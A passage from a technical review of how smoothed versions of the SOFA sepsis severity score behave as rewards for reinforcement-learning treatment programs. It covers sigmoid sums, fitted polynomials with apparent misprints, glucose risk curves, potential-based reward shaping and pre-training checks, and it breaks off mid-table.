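With a monotone spline, the designer still has to choose the anchor points, and a badly placed anchor gives a bad score. But if the anchors are in the right order, the curve can't reverse direction between them, so the method would prevent the reversal in the cxSOFA bilirubin curve.

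### Sums of sigmoids

Another approach keeps the cut-offs and blurs the jumps. A SOFA organ score is simply the number of cut-offs the patient has passed, with each one adding a point. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, replace each of these jumps with a mixture of two S-shaped curves:

smooth step = α σ((x − τ) / w_s) + (1 − α) σ((x − τ) / w_l)

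Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. τ is the cut-off, w_s is the narrow width, w_l is the wide width, and α is the share given to the narrow curve. The smoothed score is the sum of the smooth steps for every cut-off and organ. The reward is the negative of that score minus a penalty proportional to the vasopressor dose, so it is a level reward.

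The score is a modified SOFA with five organ systems.

| Organ system | Measurement | Cut-offs | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | Oxygen saturation, % | 94, 90, 85, 80 | 4 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | 1.2, 2.0, 6.0, 12.0 | 4 |
| Nervous system | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15, 13, 10, 6 | 4 |
| Kidneys | Urine output, mL/day | 500, 200 | 2 |
| Cardiovascular | Vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 | 4 |

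Wang and colleagues leave out platelets because too many values were missing and the sampling was irregular. Their score has a maximum of 18, compared with 24 for SOFA. It gives less weight to kidney failure than SOFA, which assigns 4 points for a urine output below 200 mL a day alone. It also uses oxygen saturation instead of SOFA's PaO₂/FiO₂ ratio, which adjusts for how much oxygen the patient is given. Doctors can raise saturation by giving more oxygen even if the lungs are no better, and the inspired oxygen fraction is one of the treatments this program controls.

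As printed, the formula adds points when a measurement is above a cut-off. This is right for bilirubin and vasopressors but backwards for the other three measurements, so a program that followed it literally would give a healthy oxygen saturation of 98% the maximum of 4 points. Swapping x and τ for measurements where low values are bad fixes this. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the simulated-patient benchmark with the same cut-offs, instead uses a direction sign in its safety cost, which is +1 for lactate and −1 for oxygen saturation. It is unclear whether *MedGym*'s sepsis reward is smooth, because the paper introduces it as a smooth surrogate of SOFA but later calls it discrete when comparing it with a blood-pressure reward.

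Two of the cut-offs are healthy readings, a vasopressor dose of 0 and the coma score of 15 given to a fully conscious patient. Any sigmoid equals one half at its cut-off, whatever its width, so these two readings together add at least one point to a patient's score. The coma scale has only whole numbers, so moving its cut-offs to 14.5, 12.5, 9.5 and 5.5 would reduce the problem. The lowest vasopressor cut-off needs to be a little above zero.

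A sigmoid score passes close to halfway between adjacent stepped scores at every cut-off, so choosing sigmoids fixes the anchor points even though the designer doesn't set them directly. With sigmoids of width 10 at the usual platelet cut-offs, counts of 99 and 102 would score 1.53 and 1.45, about half a point above cxSOFA.

### Choosing the width

A sum of sigmoids always moves in one direction, which is its main advantage over a polynomial. The width of the sigmoids has to be chosen, though, and the bilirubin calculations below show how much that choice affects the curve. They first place one sigmoid at each cut-off (1.2, 2.0, 6.0 and 12.0 mg/dL), then replace each with an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide sigmoid. The widths are illustrative.

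| Width, mg/dL | Score at 0.6 mg/dL (normal) | Slope at 2.0, a cut-off | Slope at 4.0, mid-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.50 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 and 1, mixed equally | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.13 |

With a width of 0.1 mg/dL, the curve is smooth but nearly flat between cut-offs, so a patient whose bilirubin falls from 4.5 to 3.5 mg/dL gets practically no reward, just as with SOFA. With a width of 1 mg/dL, the same fall earns about a quarter of a point. But a normal bilirubin of 0.6 mg/dL now scores 0.56, because the wider curves at 1.2 and 2.0 mg/dL have already begun to rise. A program could then gain reward by lowering a bilirubin level that doctors would not treat.

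Wang and colleagues do not explain in their definition why they mix two widths, but the table suggests a reason. The mixture gives a normal bilirubin about the same score as a single width of 0.5 does, and its slope in the middle of the band is roughly 70% greater. The narrow part keeps most of each jump near its cut-off, where clinicians expect it, and the wide part adds some slope between cut-offs. However, the mixture is almost twice as steep as the single curve at the cut-off, so measurement noise there changes the score almost twice as much.

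When the bands are uneven, even a wide curve can be nearly flat in the larger ones. A width of 1 gives a slope of only 0.09 in the middle of the band from 6 to 12 mg/dL. A designer could use a larger width for the higher cut-offs, but would then have more numbers to choose.

The widths also have units, which the formula doesn't show. It uses one w_s and one w_l for all organs, although the measurements range from hundredths of a microgram to hundreds of milliliters. With a width of 1 for every measurement in its original units, the urine curve would be indistinguishable from a step, and the vasopressor curve would be nearly flat. Raising the vasopressor dose from 0 to 0.25 µg/kg/min would add only 0.25 points, although that range contains all four cut-offs. The widths have to be scaled to each measurement, or the measurements put on a common scale first. The definition gives no values for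 α or the widths, so the formula alone doesn't show whether the reward is close to a staircase or a line.

Putting variables on a common scale can also cause problems. The sample reward in *medR* gives urine output a score that decays below a threshold of 40 mL, with a steepness of 5 that a code comment describes as steep. But the program first rescales urine output from a range of −3,000 to 4,400 mL to a range of 0 to 1, which makes 40 mL and 0 mL almost the same number. The score is 1 at 40 mL and falls only to 0.94 at 0 mL, so the term hardly responds. The steepness looks sensible on its own, and the problem appears only when the score is calculated for a real urine output.

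### Curves fitted to outcomes or expert judgments

All the curves so far imitate SOFA. A designer can instead fit a score to what the score is supposed to represent, such as the risk of death. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the score s(x) is the logarithm of the odds of dying:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s(x)

where p is the probability of death for a patient with measurements x. If s is a smooth function, no cut-offs are needed. A designer could use the mortality curves behind SOFA-2 directly, without converting them into bands.

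*DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) used deep learning to produce a continuous score of how ill a patient is. Its network learns to predict death in hospital from the measurements behind SOFA, taken over time. Such a score can respond to combinations and trends that a sum of organ scores misses, but nobody can check it against a printed table. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2018 sepsis system that used the estimated likelihood of death as its reward at each step, and they caution that such a reward may change the policy the program learns.

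To fit a smooth score to mortality, the designer has to decide which deaths count, over what period and in which hospitals, and check whether any of the measurements are treatments. Because the sickest patients get the highest vasopressor doses, a fitted score that includes the dose would penalize the program for giving the drug even to patients who need it. SOFA's cardiovascular component has the same weakness, but the size of the penalty is visible in the table.

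Expert judgments offer another target. If doctors look at pairs of patients and say which is more ill, a standard model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry fits a score to their answers:

probability that A is judged more ill than B = σ(s(A) − s(B))

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so the comparisons don't determine where zero is. That suits a reward based on the change in score, but a reward based on the score itself also requires choosing a zero point. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* takes its preferences from written clinical narratives.

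### An earlier case: blood glucose

Diabetes researchers were using smooth risk scores as rewards before cxSOFA was published. Blood glucose is dangerous when it is too low or too high, but the usual scale is lopsided. The target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL is near the bottom of a possible range of about 20 to 600, so a fall of 50 mg/dL can be an emergency when a rise of 50 is not.

In 1997 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published a formula that makes the scale symmetric. For a glucose level G in mg/dL,

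f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381], and risk = 10 × f(G)²

They obtained the three constants from three conditions. The ends of the possible range had to be equally far from zero, the ends of the target range had to be equally far from zero, and the risk had to reach 100 at the extremes. These conditions do the work of anchor points. In 2007 Lalo Magni and colleagues, including Kovatchev, used a version with the same shape and different constants:

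risk = 10 × {3.5506 × [(ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

| Glucose, mg/dL | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 25.0 |

Under Kovatchev's formula, 50 and 250 mg/dL are about equally risky, while under Magni's, 50 is more than three times as risky as 250. The level with the lowest risk also rises from about 112.5 to about 139 mg/dL with Magni's formula, and a program that minimizes the risk will aim for the level set by the formula's constants. The two curves therefore lead to different treatment, although both are smooth and look reasonable on a graph.

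Xie's *simglucose* (2018) is a diabetes simulator for reinforcement learning, with ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Its default is a difference reward, the fall in Kovatchev's risk from one reading to the next. In 2020 Ian Fox and colleagues trained insulin-dosing programs with a level reward, minus the Magni risk. They added a large penalty if the simulated patient's glucose reached a fatal level, so that a program could not increase its total reward by letting the patient die early.

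Neither glucose curve has a flat stretch, so a program gains a little by moving a patient from 130 to 115 mg/dL, or from 115 to 130, even though both levels are healthy. *MedGym* deliberately avoids this in its reward for patients with acute low blood pressure. The blood-pressure term is +1 between 65 and 80 mmHg. Outside that zone it falls with the square of the distance, to 0.84 at 60 mmHg and −0.44 at 50, with a minimum of −2. Wang and colleagues explain that if the reward kept rising with pressure, the maximum drug dose could become the best choice. Like a SOFA band, the flat zone keeps the reward constant through small changes in a patient who is doing well, but the term does not jump at either edge.

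## Fitting errors and misleading slopes in smoothed scores

A smoothed score only works as a reward if it rises when the patient gets sicker. *TECM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for each of the six organ scores in cxSOFA, and anyone can test them in a spreadsheet. The results below apply to the printed formulas. Several contain what look like misprints, which the code used for training may not share. Liu and colleagues posted the paper on 2 December 2025 and do not appear to have published a corrected version or the code since.

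### The bilirubin curve

The printed liver score for a bilirubin level x is

min(4, 1.137 × 10⁻⁷ x⁴ − 3.613 × 10⁻⁵ x³ + 2.685 × 10⁻³ x² + 9.831 × 10⁻³)

The last term looks wrong because it is a tiny constant where an x term would normally be. As printed, the formula gives 0.81, 1.69, 2.01 and 1.93 at SOFA's cut-offs of 20, 32, 101 and 204 µmol/L. With the last term multiplied by x, the formula gives 1.00, 2.00, 2.99 and 3.93, close to SOFA's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The missing x is almost certainly a misprint, and the other coefficients are probably right, since an error in any of them would make the fit worse. The figures below include the x.

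The curve is accurate at the cut-offs but very inaccurate between them. The table compares it with SOFA and with straight lines through the same anchor points.

| Bilirubin, µmol/L (mg/dL) | SOFA | Straight lines | cxSOFA, with x restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1.2) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 (1.9) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 (2.9) | 2 | 2.26 | 3.40 |
| 75 (4.4) | 2 | 2.62 | 4 (4.20 before the cap) |
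| 101 (5.9) | 2 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 120 (7.0) | 3 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| 150 (8.8) | 3 | 3.48 | −2.49 |
| 167 (9.8) | 3 | 3.64 | −3.31 |
| 190 (11.1) | 3 | 3.86 | −0.84 |
| 204 (11.9) | 3 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

Before the cap of 4 is applied, the curve peaks at about 4.2 near 73 µmol/L. It then falls and is below zero between about 128 and 193 µmol/L, with a minimum near 167. Because the formula has no floor, a patient with severe liver failure can get a much better liver score than a healthy person. The downward slope is a spurious gradient, which comes from the fit and does not reflect the patient's condition. Near 128 µmol/L, each further rise of 8 µmol/L lowers the score by about a point, and the program receives a positive difference reward for that drop.

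If a patient's bilirubin rises from 75 to 165 µmol/L, the liver score falls from 4 to −3.3, and the program receives a reward of about +7.3. SOFA gives a reward of −1 for the same change, and the straight lines match it to within 0.01. For comparison, the penalty for death in *TECM* is −15.

The effect on whole stays is worse. If nothing else changes and there is no discounting, the rewards for a patient whose bilirubin rises from 75 to 165 and who then dies add up to −7.7. For a patient whose bilirubin falls from 165 to 75 and who survives, they add up to −7.3, which is almost the same. With SOFA, the totals would be −16 and +1.

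A floor at zero would not be enough, because the rise from 75 to 165 would still earn 4 points and every level between 128 and 193 would count as perfectly healthy.

### How far the error would spread

Liu and colleagues also use the six organ scores to describe the patient to their deep-learning programs, without the measurements behind them. Bilirubin levels of 20, 120 and 196.5 µmol/L all give a liver score of about 1, so a program could not distinguish a nearly normal liver from a failing one. It also could not learn to correct for the bad reward, because its input lacks the necessary information.

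The scores also determine which of the doctors' decisions count as good. If bilirubin rises from 75 one morning to 165 the next, and the values between are filled in along a straight line, the rewards for the six four-hour steps are 0.25, 1.12, 1.64, 1.85, 1.62 and 0.81. All are positive, so all six heparin doses would count as good treatment unless another organ score outweighed the liver score. Liu and colleagues then choose between trained programs by their agreement with good treatment. The deaths they count when comparing SOFA and cxSOFA do not depend directly on the curve.

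It is hard to say how much harm this would do. The program chooses heparin doses, and heparin is not an obvious way to raise bilirubin, so the program would probably have little success steering patients toward the dip. More likely, it would wrongly credit whatever dose a patient was receiving when their bilirubin rose. Wang and colleagues found that bilirubin was nearly constant during many stays in a different group of sepsis patients, the one used for *MedGym*, which would limit the problem further. However, about 30% of Liu and colleagues' patients from MIMIC-IV, one of their two databases, had surgery on the liver, bile ducts or pancreas. High and changing bilirubin should be more common in that group.

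The program may also never have reached the faulty part of the curve. Both databases come from American hospitals, which usually report bilirubin in mg/dL. If the code did not convert the units, a severe level of 12 mg/dL would score only 0.44. This would keep the dip out of the data, but it would also remove most of the liver score.

### Why the curve swings

In 1901 the German mathematician Carl Runge showed that fitting a polynomial through more points can make it less accurate between them, an effect now called Runge's phenomenon. He took the smooth, bell-shaped function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 and fitted polynomials through evenly spaced points on it. As he added points and raised the degree, the polynomials swung more widely near the ends of the interval.

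The bilirubin curve has a milder form of the problem in Runge's example. Its degree is only 4, but its anchor points are very unevenly spaced, at 0, 20, 32, 101 and 204 µmol/L. The score has to rise by a full point between 20 and 32, and because a quartic cannot change slope abruptly, the curve is still climbing at 0.086 points per µmol/L at 32. At that rate it would gain almost 6 points by 101, where it should have gained only one. It therefore overshoots and comes back down, passing through 101 while falling at 0.085 points per µmol/L. It keeps falling until 167, then climbs more than 7 points to reach the last anchor.

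The standard formula for interpolation error explains why the widest gap is the worst. When a polynomial passes through points on a smooth function, its error at x is

(x − x₀)(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ) × (a factor that depends on how sharply the function bends)

where x₀ to xₙ are the anchor points. In the middle of the gap from 20 to 32, the product of the distances is about 12 million. In the middle of the gap from 101 to 204 it is about 6.5 billion, or roughly 500 times as much. SOFA isn't a smooth function, so the formula does not give the exact error here, but it does show where to look for trouble.

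The coma-scale curve in cxSOFA is also a quartic, but its anchor points, at 0, 6, 10, 13 and 15, are much more evenly spaced, and the slope between them changes gradually. The score falls with each whole-number step from 3, the lowest possible reading, to 15.

| Glasgow Coma Scale | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cxSOFA | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.51 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

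The coma curve has two small flaws. A fully awake patient scores slightly below zero, and a patient in the deepest coma scores below 4 because the curve reaches 4 only at a reading of 0, which does not exist. Neither flaw reverses a reward. The platelet cubic is also sound, since it falls steadily to its floor.

Polynomials can therefore work, but someone has to look at the curve between the anchor points. For bilirubin, a simple change of scale would have been enough. If u is the natural logarithm of x/20, the cubic

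1 + 2.845u − 1.744u² + 0.463u³

passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 20, 32, 101 and 204 µmol/L and rises everywhere. It needs a floor at zero, which it reaches near 15 µmol/L, and a cap at 4. With this curve, a rise from 75 to 165 gives a reward of −0.8. The logarithm helps because it spreads out the crowded low cut-offs and brings the high ones closer together.

### Creatinine and urine output

The kidney formula takes the larger of a creatinine score and a urine-output score, as SOFA does. The creatinine score is a quartic with a printed cubic coefficient of −48.889 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the score zero at every creatinine level a patient could plausibly have. Changing the coefficient to −8.889 × 10⁻⁷ gives scores of 1.00, 2.00, 3.02 and 4.09 at 110, 170, 299 and 440 µmol/L, before the cap. The leading 4 in the printed coefficient therefore seems to be another misprint.

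The corrected curve never falls as creatinine rises above its floor, but it is nearly flat around 320 µmol/L. A 25% rise in creatinine, from 280 to 350 µmol/L, adds only 0.12 points, whereas straight lines through the same cut-offs would add about 0.5. A slope in the right direction can still be too shallow to be useful, and here the smoothed curve is almost as flat as a stepped score within a single band.

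The urine-output part is harder to repair. Read literally, with x in mL per day, it is

min(4, max(0, 2.015 × 10⁻⁸ x³ + 3.811 × 10⁻⁶ x²)) − 8.523 × 10⁻³ x + 4.696

This gives 3.0 at 320 mL and 4.1 at 520 mL, so a patient whose kidneys begin to recover scores about a point worse. The brackets may be in the wrong place, but applying the floor and cap to the whole expression makes the result worse, because every urine output above about 510 mL then scores 4, including a healthy 1,500 mL. Since the kidney formula takes the larger of its two parts, most patients with healthy kidneys would then receive the maximum score.

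Changing the sign of the squared term makes the curve pass almost exactly through 3 at 200 mL and 2 at 500 mL, which suggests a third misprint. But the cubic still turns upward and returns to 4 at about 714 mL. No simple correction gives a sensible urine score, and the team seems unlikely to have trained on any of these versions without noticing the problem. The bilirubin problem is different because the obvious correction reproduces the cut-offs but leaves the dip in place.

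### Blood pressure and drug doses

The cardiovascular formula takes the largest of several scores, one for mean arterial pressure and one for each drug. The formula for the pressure score is missing a sign and makes most sense as 14 − pressure/5, with a floor at zero. This gives 0 at 70 mmHg, 2 at 60 and 4 at 50. SOFA gives 1 point to any pressure below 70 mmHg in a patient who is not on these drugs, so at 50 mmHg the two scores differ by 3 points. The pressure score also has no cap, so a pressure of 40 mmHg scores 6.

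The steeper line is defensible because a pressure of 50 mmHg is far more dangerous than one of 68, yet SOFA scores them the same. But besides smoothing SOFA, the line can make low blood pressure four or more times as important, and a designer should make that choice openly.

For dopamine, the formula is a cubic with a cap of 4:

−3.365 × 10⁻⁴ x³ − 6.254 × 10⁻⁵ x² + 0.208x + 2

The smoothed score is 3.00 at 5 µg/kg/min and 3.97 at 15, close to SOFA's cut-offs. It falls above about 14 µg/kg/min and reaches 3.44 at 20, so raising the dose from 14 to 20 increases the reward by about half a point. At 25 the score is 1.90, lower than for a patient on a very small dose.

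The more common problem is at the other end of the curve, where the dose is zero and the formula gives 2. The printed version makes no exception for patients who are not taking dopamine, so they would all have a cardiovascular score of at least 2. A constant cancels in a difference reward, but this one also hides other changes. For example, an improvement in blood pressure from 60 to 70 mmHg earns no reward, because the pressure score is already no higher than 2.

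The norepinephrine part is the smaller of 10 × dose + 3 and an indicator that is 1 if the patient is receiving the drug and 0 if not. It can never be more than 1, so the dopamine constant is always larger, and norepinephrine has no effect on the score. Liu and colleagues presumably meant the score to be 10 × dose + 3, capped at 4, whenever the dose is above zero. That version fits SOFA's bands, but it jumps from 0 to 3 as soon as the drug is started, so cxSOFA would not be continuous at a dose of zero.

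### A price on every increment of treatment

Even the intended norepinephrine formula changes what the program learns to avoid. If a patient has a pressure of 60 mmHg on 0.05 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, doubling the dose to 0.10 leaves the cardiovascular SOFA score at 3. Under the intended cxSOFA formula, the score rises from 3.5 to 4.0, so the program loses half a point. If the higher dose raises the pressure to 70 mmHg, the pressure score drops from 2 to 0, but the cardiovascular score stays at 4 because the dose determines it. The program regains the half point only if another organ improves or the dose later falls.

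SOFA also adds points for treatment, but only at its cut-offs. The smoothed version adds points across the whole dose range, in this case 0.1 points for each 0.01 µg/kg/min up to the cap.

How much this penalty matters depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the program doubles the dose for 24 hours, or six steps, and then returns to the old dose. With a difference reward, it loses 0.5 points at the start and gets 0.5 back at the end. At γ = 0.99, the net loss is about 0.03. With a level reward, it loses 0.5 points at each of the six steps, for a discounted total of about 2.9, which is a hundred times the loss under the difference reward.

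Wang and colleagues use their sigmoid SOFA as a level reward and add a separate dose penalty, so the program is penalized twice for the same drug. Some penalty is reasonable, because vasopressors can do harm. But the size of the penalty within SOFA depends on cut-offs that the score's developers chose to describe how ill a patient is, not on an estimate of how much harm an extra 0.01 µg/kg/min does.

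Moreno and colleagues give another reason to keep treatment out of the score when possible. Practice varies with what a hospital has available and what its doctors prefer, so two equally ill patients can have different scores. Treatment can also make a patient look healthier than they are. The paper notes that a patient in severe heart failure on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood will often have an arterial oxygen pressure above 400 mmHg. The cxSOFA lung score would then be zero.

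A cleaner design would score the circulation from measurements alone and put the penalty for drug use in a separate term, with a weight that doctors can discuss. The right measurements are hard to find, because blood pressure alone looks normal in a patient kept alive by a high drug dose. Moreno and colleagues suggest lactate as a possible addition to SOFA, but warn that it changes slowly and that liver function and some drugs also affect it.

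### Sigmoids at the edge of a range

The sigmoid SOFA has no dips, but its lowest vasopressor cut-off is zero, so an untreated patient gets half a point for a drug they are not receiving.

The stepped version of the score, which Wang and colleagues print in *MedGym*, already contains the error. It adds a point when a dose is equal to or above a cut-off, and one cut-off is zero, so an untreated patient gets a full point. The coma scale scoring has the same fault, so readings of 15, 13, 10 and 6 each score one point more than in SOFA. Smoothing reduces the error at these readings from one point to about half a point, but also makes the error harder to notice.

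The lowest sigmoid is steepest at a dose of zero, and half of it covers negative doses, which cannot occur. The table uses an illustrative width of 0.02 µg/kg/min for all four sigmoids.

| Vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped score, as printed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of sigmoids | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.42 | 3.50 |

An untreated patient scores 0.58 because the tails of the higher sigmoids add a little to the half point. In a level reward over a fixed period, an error that is the same for every policy does not affect which one is best, so the extra half point for a fully awake patient is nearly harmless as long as the patient stays awake. The vasopressor error does matter, because it depends on the action. Under a rule that gave untreated patients zero, the lowest cut-off would add a full-point penalty for starting the drug.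 With the sigmoid, that penalty is at most half a point and grows gradually with the dose.

### Checks before training

A few minutes of plotting would reveal most of these faults. The simplest check is for monotonicity, meaning the score always moves in the same direction as the patient gets sicker. A designer can calculate the score at closely spaced values, such as every 1 µmol/L of bilirubin from 0 to 500, and look for any move in the wrong direction. Checking a fitted curve only at the cut-offs is useless, because the fit is designed to be right at those points. When a score takes the larger of two parts, as the kidney score does, each part needs its own plot. Flat stretches are acceptable if the designer intends them, as in the healthy range.

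The range also needs checking. Each organ score should stay between 0 and 4, and the largest reward that one step can produce should be reasonable compared with the reward for survival or death. A cap like the one that Raghu and colleagues put on lactate would have reduced the +7.3 reward for rising bilirubin but left it positive, so limiting the size of rewards does not replace the first check.

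Measurement error affects the reward most where the curve is steepest. At 204 µmol/L, the bilirubin quartic rises by 0.46 points per µmol/L. A reading of 200 instead of 204, an error of 2%, changes the score by 1.7 points, which is more than SOFA would change if the same error crossed a cut-off.

Designers should also test the formula with missing values, values in the wrong units, and values outside the range used for the fit. The cxSOFA lung formula has separate inputs for patients on and off a ventilator and takes the higher of the two scores. If a program records the unused input as zero, every patient gets 4 points. The formula has no rule for an empty input. Running a few invented patients through the finished code would reveal the problem, but plotting the curve would not.

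The last check is whether the smoothed score agrees with the original on the training data. For each organ, the two should stay within about a point of each other unless the designer meant to change the score. At a bilirubin of 165 µmol/L, the gap is 6.3 points. It also helps to list every step at which the two scores move in opposite directions and have a doctor review a sample. A high correlation between the total scores is weak evidence of agreement, because many patients with normal bilirubin can mask a serious error in the few with liver failure.

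These checks should all use the function that the training program calls, since the code may contain errors even if the formula in the paper is correct. Wang and colleagues have released the code for *MedGym*, so other researchers can run the checks on its reward, but for cxSOFA they have only the paper.

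## What theory predicts about learning with smoothed rewards

Smoothing a severity score can change which policy earns the highest return and how much data and training a treatment program needs to find that policy. With unlimited data and training, only the first effect would remain.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A sepsis reward that credited falls in SOFA without penalizing rises would have the same flaw, because a patient who got worse and then recovered would generate more reward than one who stayed well.

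Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds this amount to the reward at each step:

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The method, called potential-based shaping, changes the rewards without changing which policies are best.

The proof is short, and Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets it out line by line. It starts from the Bellman equation for the best policy under the original reward. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

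Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × highest value of (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore moves all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The identity holds for every policy, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best.

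If the potential is the negative of the severity score, the added reward is S − γS′, where S is the current score and S′ the next one. The theorem holds for any potential, so the best policy is the same whether the score is stepped or smoothed. Even cxSOFA's faulty bilirubin curve would leave the best policy unchanged, although it could slow training.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. Many other changes may be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set for a given task. A smoothed reward without the potential form may therefore change the recommended treatment or leave it unchanged, depending on how patients respond.

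The guarantee has a condition on how episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. The potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy affects which state comes last but not which comes first. In an example from the paper, one goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the program chooses the goal with zero reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

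Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends solves this problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same requirement. The requirement also applies when an episode runs out of time, as many sepsis records do after 72 hours. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, so it does not apply if the designer refits the smoothed score during training.

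If the final potential is zero, the last shaping reward equals the whole of the previous severity score, whatever the final score is. Without discounting, a patient with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 5 receives rewards of 3, 1 and 5, while a patient with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 5 receives 0, 0 and 9. Both totals equal the starting score of 9, as would the total for a patient who started at 9 and died. The score can therefore guide learning without changing which treatment is best. None of the sepsis rewards compared earlier includes this final reward.

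Many designers may not want invariance, which *medR* points out is only useful if the original reward, in this case mortality, already defines ideal treatment. It therefore still uses potential functions to track a patient's health, but designs a new reward from them. Smoothing a severity score changes the goal if the score is part of it.

### What the usual difference reward adds up to

The usual difference reward is S − S′, without the γ. Riachi and colleagues note that SOFA-based sepsis rewards do not have the potential form, and the missing γ is one reason. Over n steps, with scores from S_0 to S_n, the discounted sum is

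(S_0 − S_1) + γ(S_1 − S_2) + … + γ^(n−1) (S_{n−1} − S_n)

Each score in the middle appears twice. S_t has a weight of −γ^(t−1) as the end of one step and +γ^t as the start of the next, which leaves −(1−γ)γ^(t−1). The sum is therefore

S_0 − (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) S_t − γ^(n−1) S_n

where Σ runs from t = 1 to n−1.

When γ is 1, the middle term disappears, which leaves the first score minus the last, as in the earlier example. The final score still depends on the treatment, so the reward can change the best policy. In *TECM*, where the only other reward is −15 for death, lowering the final score by one point is worth roughly as much as lowering the risk of death by 7 percentage points. In the 2017 reward of Raghu and colleagues, a SOFA point is worth 0.125 and survival is worth 30 more than death, so lowering the final score by one point is worth only about as much as lowering the risk of death by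 0.4 percentage points. Smoothing the score alters this trade-off in both designs, but it could change treatment much more in *TECM*.

When γ is below 1, the weights on the later scores still add up to 1, but some of the weight moves from the final score to the ones before it. The table shows the split for a stay of 18 four-hour steps.

| γ | Weight on the final score | Weight shared by the 17 scores before it |
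|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 83% |

In a very long stay, the final score has almost no weight. The return from the difference reward is then S_0 minus (1−γ) times the discounted sum of all later scores. Apart from the constant S_0, this is the return from a level reward on a smaller scale. The difference and level rewards therefore favor the same policies in that limit, although they can favor different ones over a few days.

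The lactate term in the 2017 reward does not have the potential form, even when γ is 1, because tanh limits large changes more than small ones. If lactate rises by 3 mmol/L in one step, the term subtracts 2 × tanh(3), or 1.99, from the total reward. If lactate then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next three steps, the term adds 3 × 1.52, or 4.57. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the total reward has risen by about 2.6. Limiting changes in a smoothed score in the same way would create the same problem.

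### Level rewards

A level reward makes the score itself the goal at every step, so smoothing the score changes that goal. Suppose one treatment keeps a patient's platelets at 102 for 18 steps, while another raises them to 149 in the first step and holds them there. Under SOFA, the two treatments have the same return with either form of reward. Under cxSOFA with γ = 0.99, the second treatment's return is higher by 0.94 with a difference reward and by 15.6 with a level reward. The 15.6 difference is slightly larger than the penalty for death in *TECM*.

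*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward with one term for the score's level and another for its change. The level coefficient is only a tenth the size of the change coefficient, but a patient whose score is one point higher throughout an 18-step stay loses about 1.65 in reward through the level term and nothing through the change term. The reward used by Wang and colleagues accumulates continuously, so any distortion in the smoothed score affects the total for as long as the patient remains in the affected range.

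### A choice that reverses

Smoothing a score can reverse a decision even when it never reverses which of two patients is rated healthier. Suppose a patient has a platelet count of 102, and a treatment is equally likely to change it to 149 or 99. Without treatment, the count stays at 102 and the difference reward is zero.

Under SOFA, the reward is 0 for the rise to 149 and −1 for the fall to 99, so the expected reward of treating is −0.5. Under cxSOFA, the rewards are 0.94 and −0.05, so the expected reward is about +0.45. A program that maximizes only the reward at this step would withhold the treatment under SOFA and give it under cxSOFA.

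Neither program's choice depends much on the odds. The SOFA program would not choose the treatment even if the chance of falling to 99 were 1%, because its reward registers no benefit from the treatment. The cxSOFA program would choose it until that chance reached about 95%.

Sums of sigmoids can give either answer, depending on their width in platelet units.

| Score | Expected reward of treating |
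|---|---|
| SOFA | −0.50 |
| Sigmoids of width 1 | −0.11 |
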